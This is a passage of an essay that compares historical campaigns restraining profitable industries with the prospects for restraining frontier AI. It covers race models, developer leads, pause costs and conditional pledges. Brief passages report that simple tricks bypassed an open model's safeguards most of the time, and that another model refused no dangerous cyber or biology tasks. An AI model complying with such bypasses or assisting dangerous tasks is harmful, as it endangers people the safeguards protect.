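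### Olson and the advantage of small, rich groups

These models also give every person the same resources, but companies can hire lobbyists. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why companies are more likely than the public to do this.

Suppose a new rule would cost five companies $1 billion in total and benefit 100 million people by $20 each. The public would gain twice what the companies would lose. But each company has $200 million at stake and can sensibly spend several million fighting the rule, while few citizens would give up a week for $20, especially as they would get the money anyway if other people did the work. It is also possible to see who is failing to contribute among five companies, but not among 100 million people. So the small group organises, the large one mostly does not, and the rule may fail. This reasoning implies that a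 minority can defeat a majority, but that companies protecting their profits are the minority most likely to do so.

Moral commitment can solve the same problem, because a committed person will act even if somebody else would do the work for her. A Quaker who believed that silence about slavery was a sin could not leave it to her neighbours to speak out. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that moving first often puts people at a disadvantage even when many share reasons to change, and committed people are the most willing to accept this. Olson thought his theory less useful for philanthropic and religious groups than for economic ones.

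Commitment is rarely enough on its own. The British abolitionists had the Dissenters' money and chapels, and they asked most supporters only for a signature, so a small core could do most of the work. A movement that needs millions of people to make continuing sacrifices still faces Olson's free-rider problem, since most of them will not be that committed. Commitment is also harder to sustain when the other side can offer its critics well-paid jobs and company shares, a temptation AI researchers face far more than the London committee did.

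### The 3.5 percent figure

Another popular number comes from data that the political scientist Erica Chenoweth collected with Maria Stephan on mass movements since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. In the original data, no movement failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

Chenoweth has since cautioned that the 3.5 percent figure describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. Bahrain's 2011 uprising failed with a larger share of the population taking part, and many movements have won with a smaller one. A movement that can bring 3.5 percent of a country onto the streets probably has much wider support already, so the turnout may reflect that support more than it causes the victory. In addition, the campaigns opposed governments, which need soldiers and officials to obey them. A company can keep selling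 a product despite protests by 3.5 percent of the population, as long as customers buy it and the law allows it.

No fixed percentage carries over to an industry, and it is unclear which group the percentage should measure. For the abolitionists, it could be the Quakers' tiny share of the population, the Saints' share of the Commons, or the far larger share of men who signed petitions. In an AI company, a tenth of the engineers might be able to stop a project if nobody else could do their work, but a tenth of the customers probably could not, and a tenth of the shareholders might not try.

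## Other profitable practices and technologies that were restrained

Abolition is famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often such campaigns win. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects other cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

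### Geoengineering

The best-known form of geoengineering is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In his geoengineering study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), which has the same title as his nuclear study, Heninger estimates a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a benefit to the world of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. No country had tried it as of March 2023.

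Scientists held solar geoengineering back mainly by refusing to work on it. Before 2006 the subject was taboo, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than fifty a year. Researchers proposed two outdoor experiments after 2010 but carried out neither. Most climate scientists opposed such work, so public funders rarely paid for it, and environmental groups lobbied advisory committees and governments against specific experiments. Governments could then say, correctly, that nobody had shown the method to be safe.

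This is impressive for a small number of people, but it is less clear how much commercial pressure they had to overcome. The trillions would go to the world as a whole. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little and risk a public backlash. No industry was making money from geoengineering, so its opponents had hardly any commercial incentive to override.

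### Nuclear power

Nuclear power did have an industry behind it. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They never defeated nuclear power in national politics, but the federal safety regulator kept tightening its rules, sometimes while plants were under construction, and costs soared. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have completed only two reactors that they began after 1978, both at Vogtle in Georgia.

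To estimate what the country gave up, Heninger supposes that better rules would have made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The United States generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that moved from coal to nuclear, the saving would be:

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. These are upper figures because they assume nuclear power would replace all coal power, which supplied only a fifth of American electricity by 2022. If nuclear replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and cleaner air would prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year.

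Heninger does not know whether activists meant to price nuclear power out of the market or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built new plants. If the regulator's indifference was the cause, the American case provides little evidence about committed minorities.

The decision was openly political in Italy and Germany. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. A later government estimated that this had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany responded to Fukushima by closing its plants, the last in April 2023. Economists whom Heninger cites estimate that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths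 a year. They put the gain from avoiding nuclear waste and accidents at $0.2 billion.

France kept its reactors even though the same accidents were in the news there. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government had decided to run the country largely on nuclear power and announced the plan without debate in parliament. Protests were large but achieved much less than elsewhere, and France still got about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power when Heninger wrote.

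Not all of the opponents' victories have lasted. Sweden voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power gradually, a year after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age*. Decades later, Sweden still got more than 40 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. *Italy's nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear*, an opinion piece in The European, welcomes Italy's turn back towards nuclear power. In the United States, public support for nuclear power was 72 percent in 2025, according to The Fulcrum. Technology companies are among the main backers of its revival there because their data centres need the power, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The AI boom is therefore helping to undo one of the restraints that AI Impacts studied as a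 possible precedent for AI.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for some of a much larger group to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using such trials against Covid-19 cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes the restraint to the ethics committees that must approve medical research. People blame a committee if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths among people who were waiting for a vaccine. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

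The estimate looks too high. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces how challenge trials lost their appeal during 2020. In March their supporters expected conventional trials to be slow. Then the American government spent more than $18 billion on vaccines, Pfizer and Moderna began large conventional trials in July, and the virus spread so fast that they had results by November. Preparing a challenge trial could take from a few months to more than a year. A conventional trial could start and finish sooner, and it gave better data on safety.

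Some people still think forgoing challenge trials was a missed opportunity. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that they would have brought approval forward by one to eight months. The risk of death for a young, healthy volunteer was also small, at about 1 in 250,000. But a company that expected its ordinary trial to finish first had little commercial incentive to run a challenge trial.

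In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of Heninger's research for AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa says that the value at stake was hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. He cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because he does not know who could have captured that value. Nobody pays an electricity company for the lung disease it prevents, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty, which affects all three cases, the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation.

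### Prohibition in America and Britain

American brewers and distillers had no trouble making money from their product. Their industry was the fifth-largest in the country when Prohibition, the national ban on making and selling alcohol, shut it down in January 1920, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an extract from a history by Daniel Okrent.

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, beat them. Earlier temperance groups had also campaigned for other causes, from vegetarianism to forest conservation, but the League wanted only to abolish alcohol. It ran no candidates. It supported anyone from either party who would vote for a ban, even if he drank, and campaigned against anyone who would not. Its chief strategist, Wayne Wheeler, said he worked "with minorities". If one candidate has 48 percent of the vote and the other has 46, the remaining 6 percent can choose the winner,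 and if those voters care only about alcohol, both candidates have to listen to them. In Ohio the League opposed seventy sitting legislators and defeated all of them, and in 1905 it also defeated the governor.

The British abolitionists' list of pledged candidates in 1832 was a milder form of this tactic. The League relied mostly on fear.

Events also helped the campaign for Prohibition. Liquor taxes had supplied up to 40 percent of federal revenue, so Congress could hardly afford a ban until a national income tax replaced them in 1913. Then the United States went to war with Germany, and the League drew attention to the big brewers' German names. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) concludes that Prohibition would probably have failed without the war.

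Prohibition did some of what its supporters wanted. Problem drinking and deaths from cirrhosis of the liver fell substantially in the early years, according to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. But millions of people still wanted to drink, and smugglers and illegal bars served them. Newberry Library quotes a senator who said Americans "voted dry and drank wet". The League had frightened legislators but had not persuaded people in the cities, where many immigrants thought the law was aimed at them. When the Depression cut income tax receipts, the government wanted liquor tax revenue again, and the states ratified repeal in December 1933.

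The Anti-Saloon League's record is the best evidence outside abolition that a committed minority can defeat a large and profitable industry. It also shows the risk of winning by pressure alone, because Prohibition required compliance from everyone who drank, while the ban on the slave trade required it only from merchants and shipowners.

British campaigners also sought prohibition but failed. *The Effects of Indulgence in Alcohol* (1919), an article in *The Hospital*, expected America's example to encourage them. It acknowledged that "vast interests" profited from alcohol, but put much of the blame for the debate's bad temper on the reformers, whose offensive manners had brought their cause into contempt. In September 1921, *The Prohibition Issue* (1921) dismissed the idea that a ban was a live issue in Britain. A visiting American campaigner, "Pussyfoot" Johnson, had made no real impression.

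These opinions of two contemporaries cannot establish why the campaign failed. Still, Britain had fought Germany for longer than the United States had, and had restricted alcohol sales during the war, so the war cannot fully explain American Prohibition. The League's local work may explain part of the difference. By 1913, before it asked for a national law, it had helped to ban alcohol town by town and state by state in nearly half the area of the United States.

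### CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and destroying ozone, which shields people from most ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. Meanwhile it paid for research and a publicity campaign, and argued that any restriction should wait.

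Campaigners against CFCs won quickly on spray cans, which could use a pump or another gas instead. Consumer companies began dropping CFCs in 1975, and the United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. Many European governments refused to follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. This is a clear example of the competitive pressure on a country that acts early. When American officials proposed wider limits in 1980, the industry blocked them. Manufacturers soon gave up research on substitutes for other uses, since nobody would pay several times as much for them while CFCs were still legal.

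In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for international limits the next year, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this requirement into a complete ban.

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of mind largely to money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them, but only a law could create the market. The Greenpeace report *Du Pont* quotes Joseph Glass, who ran the DuPont division concerned, as seeing "tremendous market potential" in the coming restrictions.

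*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) suggests that the Montreal Protocol spurred work on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although people often conclude that the treaty was easy because the substitutes already existed. Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and found few before 1987 and no rising trend. Using industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone as a comparison group, she estimated that the treaty increased patents by about 400 percent, or by 135 percent when the group was built differently. Patents climbed gradually after governments signed, whereas they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

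The ozone hole might have prompted some of this research even without a treaty. But patents rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered as for other substitutes, so public alarm is unlikely to explain most of it. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals might work, and the treaty gave it a reason to find out how to make them. That work made stricter limits affordable a few years later.

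The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so those countries could not simply take over the business that members gave up. Britain had no comparable measure after it abolished its slave trade in 1807. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 197 states have joined the protocol and none has withdrawn.

Campaigners against CFCs only partly overrode a commercial incentive, because by 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, expected to gain from a ban. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to adjust, but got much less. The campaigners' biggest contribution may have come a decade earlier, when they destroyed much of the American market for CFC aerosols. That left producers with too many factories and low prices, so DuPont had less profit to protect.

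### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who profited | Substitute or compensation | Visibility of harm | Warning shot first? | Did law bind competitors? | Did the restraint last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British slave trade and slavery | Merchants, planters | £20 million for slave-owners, nothing for slave merchants | High | No single event; revolts added pressure | British ones at once, foreign ones after decades | Yes |
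| Geoengineering | Nobody yet | Cutting emissions, at higher cost | Low: mostly forecast | No | No, but scientific norms crossed borders | Yes, as of 2023 |
| Nuclear power in the US, Germany and Italy | Builders, power companies | Coal, gas and later renewables | Accidents rare but dramatic | Yes in Germany and Italy; in the US, costs were already rising | Only within each country | For decades, now weakening in the US and Italy |
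| Nuclear power in France (campaign failed) | Builders, power companies | Imported fuel | Same | Yes, but abroad | No | No restraint |
| Covid challenge trials | Vaccine makers, though perhaps not by much | Fast ordinary trials | Low for Covid, high for past abuses | Yes, decades earlier | Through national ethics rules | Mostly; Britain ran one in 2021 |
| US Prohibition | Brewers, distillers, bars | Income tax for the government, nothing for owners | High | No, but war helped | Yes, though illegal sellers ignored it | Nearly 14 years |
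| British prohibition (campaign failed) | Brewers, distillers, pubs | None | High | No | No | No ban |
| CFCs | Chemical companies | Substitutes, mostly developed after the treaty | Low until 1985 | Yes, before the treaty | Yes, almost worldwide | Yes |

Eight cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters. The four columns between profit and outcome could combine in 16 ways, even if each held only a yes or no. The sample is also biased, because AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted. Failed campaigns leave fewer records, and nobody seems to have compiled a comparable list of them.

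A few cases can still disprove a general rule. A profitable industry does not always win, since the United States banned alcohol despite its profitable brewers. A warning shot does not always lead to restraint, since France kept building its nuclear industry while Italy closed its own. Visible harm does not always lead to a ban, since Britain never banned alcohol. The CFC treaty is an appealing model because it bound nearly every competitor and has lasted, but it was also the only case in which the largest producer expected to profit from the ban. We cannot tell from a single case whether the treaty's broad coverage or the producer's expected profit mattered more.

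### How AI differs from the slave trade

Campaigners against the slave trade could produce witnesses to its harm. AI already does some harm, but the disasters that safety-focused people fear most are forecasts, and informed people dispute them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, argues that people can keep AI under control without drastic changes in policy.

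The history of CFCs suggests how much this difference hurts advocates. Campaigners who had only a theory won the ban on spray cans, where substitutes were cheap, but they got little more until the ozone hole appeared, eleven years after the theory was published. By analogy, forecasts alone might win cheap precautions in AI, such as safety tests before release, while expensive limits would have to wait for a warning shot. Waiting could be a serious mistake. As AI Impacts points out, two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A restraint that stopped all but a few projects would therefore succeed with nuclear power but might be useless with AI.

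Slave merchants did not expect to be enslaved, but AI developers and their families would share in any global catastrophe. This should help advocates, who can appeal to developers' self-interest as well as their conscience. Shared danger does not always lead to restraint, though. DuPont's executives also depended on the ozone layer, and they still defended CFCs in 1975. The appeal to self-interest works only on developers who believe the forecast, and even they may doubt that stopping would protect them. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if her company continues, and 9 percent if it stops while its rivals go on. If it stopped, the company would lose its whole business and she would be only slightly safer. She would be much safer under a law that stopped everyone and cut the risk to 2 percent, so she could sincerely lobby for one while racing to build the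 next model.

Fear may also produce less stubborn supporters than guilt did. A Quaker who thought slavery was a sin had to oppose it even when the campaign was going badly, but someone who opposes an AI project out of fear may drop out if a few years pass without a disaster.

AI's broad benefits make restraint harder to defend, both politically and morally. Cheap sugar was enough to defeat the abolitionists in 1846, and AI offers much more, including help with medical research. Delaying it can therefore also cause deaths, as closing German nuclear plants did. Prohibition shows the risk of taking away something that millions of people enjoy. Those who want to restrain AI could reduce this risk by leaving existing products on sale and limiting only the development of more powerful ones.

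Frontier AI should be easier to police than alcohol, at least while it requires enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford. Anyone can make wine at home from fruit. AI inspectors may still find it hard to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine, a problem that nuclear regulators do not have.

The growing value of AI also makes it harder for advocates to restrain, although Britain's slave trade was growing when Parliament abolished it. DuPont gave up CFCs when they were barely profitable, and the opponents of geoengineering acted before it had an industry. But AI already has large companies, and many researchers have built careers on it. AI Impacts expects that developers will capture its value more easily than anyone could have done with nuclear power or geoengineering. A reader replying to Heninger's essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely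 Than Dystopia* argues that politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power, because a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later.

Restrictions on use might slow this growth. Technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them, and nuclear power stayed expensive partly because companies stopped building plants and learning how to build them well. Limits on selling AI could similarly cut the revenue that pays for the next model. But developers can also improve a model without selling it widely. AI Impacts is very unsure how far the nuclear pattern would apply to AI.

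Buying out the losers, as Parliament did in 1833, would be difficult. The £20 million it paid was 40 percent of a year's government spending. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year, would be $2.8 trillion. Anthropic's market value in November 2026 was more than half of that, and several of its competitors are larger. A government could end one part of a company's work without buying the whole company, but the bill could still be enormous. It might be cheaper to look for AI companies in the position DuPont was in by 1986. For instance, a developer that already pays for expensive safety tests could gain from a law that made its rivals pay for them too.

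## How competition between AI developers limits restraint

The competitive pressure on an AI developer depends on how close its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out the basic logic in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

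score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score finishes first, and precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners. Hostility, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

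Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI first. If one team then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5 percent, and its chance of finishing first with a safe AI rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54 percent. The other team therefore has reason to cut its safety too. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success from 25 percent to about 24. At 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and each team is half as likely to succeed as when both took full precautions.

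The general formula comes from weighing a very small cut, ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s* = µ ÷ (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more hostility therefore mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

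| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams are safest when none of them knows where it stands, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and hostility of 1, the leader takes almost no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent.

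Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is large and teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With µ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

### Customers, courts and regulators

The model has one race with one finish, and precautions only slow a team down. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and need people to pay for it. Readers of *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. They also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

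Customers push developers towards reliability, but only where they notice faults, and they tolerate many. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, although at its highest setting the model guesses 59 percent of the time when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A fault that appears only in rare and dangerous situations might not cost a developer any sales until it was too late.

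Liability could do more to reduce the risk. If the winner in the two-team example had to pay a fine worth half the prize when its AI caused a disaster, both teams would settle at a safety level of about 0.83, and the risk would fall from 50 percent to 17 percent. A fine as large as the prize would remove the risk. In practice, the courts must still function after the disaster and the company must be able to afford the fine, so liability suits accidents on the scale of an oil spill better than the catastrophes that worry safety-focused people most.

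The model also predicts less caution than developers show. Information on how the leading developers compare is public, and their leads are tiny, so the formula implies that they should take almost no precautions. Yet they employ safety researchers and sometimes hold back AI models. Either reputation, law and conscience restrain them somewhat, or they do not believe they are in a race with a single finish line.

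### How close the rivals are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, with Anthropic ahead on software. By late October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was not far behind, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

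On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index, where the previous record was 169, according to the next month's issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had equated a gap of 8 points with about four months, which suggests that 5 points is a lead of ten or eleven weeks. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis still put Anthropic first overall, but OpenAI led on robotics and on one of its main science tests. A lead calculated from past scores can overstate how long the leader has, because its rivals may have their next models nearly ready.

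The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is wider. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Earlier open models trailed by similar amounts at release, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

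Three months is probably near the low end of estimates of how far open models trail the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot practise for. For skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a gap of six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that when Kimi appeared in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above every model except Claude Opus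 5.5.

All of these figures describe models on public release. As Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### What a pause would cost the leader

If rivals carry on at the same speed, the sum is simple:

lead after the pause = lead before it − length of the pause

The eight-day figure in the table is only the time between two releases, but it gives the right order of magnitude for the lead over the nearest rival.

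| Length of pause | Against the nearest rival (8 days) | Against the best open model (93 days) | Against open models in cyber (6–7 months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 6 days behind | 79 days ahead | About 6 months ahead |
| Three months | 83 days behind | 2 days ahead | 3–4 months ahead |
| One year | 357 days behind | 272 days behind | 5–6 months behind |

A company can pause training for two weeks without much commercial harm, because it can keep selling the models it already has, and few customers would leave over a six-day pause. Each of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks.

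A three-month delay would put Anthropic about one generation of models behind. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. The company would be charging for an older model while customers could get one of nearly the same quality for free.

If a company paused training for a year, the best model anyone could download would be nine months ahead of its own. A company that paused training alone probably couldn't survive that while paying for the computers it had ordered. Anthropic's commitment to spend $70 billion on computing within twelve months comes to $2.7 billion every two weeks, though much of that capacity serves paying customers and would still earn money during a pause. Rivals would also be buying computers. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, and that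 AI may be starting to speed up AI research. If it does, each month of delay will set the company back further than the month before.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because some of the developers behind the leader learn from it by hiring its staff, reading its papers or training on its models' answers (distillation). If the leader stopped, these developers would probably slow down too. The effect would be much weaker on the two or three companies that are level with the leader and do their own research than on the makers of open models.

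Restraint can be worthwhile even if it only gives defenders more time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which had strong capabilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its competitors look careless. But Bogaart and colleagues describe a separate test at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

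*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that nobody could restrict such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. That goes too far, since five months is long enough to repair a lot of software. But many safety-focused people think controlling very capable AI is a research problem that has been open for years, and five months is too short to solve a problem like that.

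### Few companies and scarce chips

An agreement looks more promising than a pause by one company, because it would have to bind very few parties. About five companies are anywhere near the frontier, and they all need large numbers of specialised chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so American law could reach most of it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees the chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within a country, and more pessimistic about agreements between countries.

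China's chip shortage is severe. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI sites and estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be only about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now.

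Estimates of the gap between China and the United States in AI computing power vary. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies that Nvidia produces more than 200 times as much. That figure may come from comparing Huawei's past production with Nvidia's future production. Even the newer, smaller estimate is a very large gap.

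That gap depends partly on American export controls, which limit the chips that Nvidia may sell to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China anyway, enough for nearly nine sites the size of Horinger, which uses about 170 megawatts. Policy could also change. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

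A Chinese company with access to far less computing power made a model only three months behind the frontier, which counts against the case that chips give leverage. Access to chips seems to limit how many people a developer can serve, and perhaps whether it can lead, more than how soon it can follow. An agreement that covered only American companies could therefore hold back the frontier for a while, but Chinese developers would reach the point where the Americans had stopped. An important unknown is whether they could go much further without anyone to follow.

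### The less careful rival

People who oppose unilateral restraint argue that it hands the lead to somebody worse. Some evidence supports the claim that rivals would be worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the dangerous cyber and biology tasks it received. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer enforce any limits. British abolition also shifted some of the slave trade to foreigners, but they had to buy ships and find crews, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing.

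When the competitors are states, the worry is that a rival will gain power, as well as that it will be careless. Carlsmith supports restraint in general, but says its main dangers include giving ground to authoritarian governments and concentrating power in whatever body enforces restraint.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because every developer can make it about every other. The race model predicts more risk when five companies each race to keep the lead from the other four than when any one of them has a secure lead. The leader's extra care also has to reduce risk by more than the added hurry increases it. The argument works best for a company that is much more careful than its rivals and comfortably ahead of them, but on the November figures no company is comfortably ahead.

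### Pledges to stop if others do

The two-team example is a prisoner's dilemma, because each team does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the real situation may be more favorable to restraint. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country should rush too. But if the competitor holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt, where hunters catch the stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

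The outcome in this example depends on what the players believe. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that thought the risk was 2 percent would rush regardless and would refuse any agreement to slow down. People trying to restrain AI may therefore achieve more by convincing the other players that the danger is real than by drafting a treaty.

In a stag hunt, it makes sense to promise to stop if others stop, and at least one leading executive has come close to making that promise. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, recounts this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* but saw no sign that the companies would pause.

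Such a statement requires nothing of the developer until everyone else agrees. Hassabis also spoke of advocating a pause, which is less than promising one. The statement still has some value, because developers can't start to coordinate a pause without saying they are willing to join, and a rival who responds in kind makes the next step easier. A serious pledge would specify which developers have to stop, what counts as stopping, the date and who checks compliance.

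The condition "if everyone else does" is also very hard to meet. Suppose each of five developers has a 70 percent chance of accepting, independently of the others. There is only a 17 percent chance that all five accept, but a 53 percent chance that at least four do. A pledge that needed only four companies would therefore be far more likely to take effect, though the fifth could then take the lead, and companies would be tempted to hold out, hoping to be the fifth. Governments could remove that temptation by legally requiring the last company to follow the pledge too.

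### Checking that others have stopped

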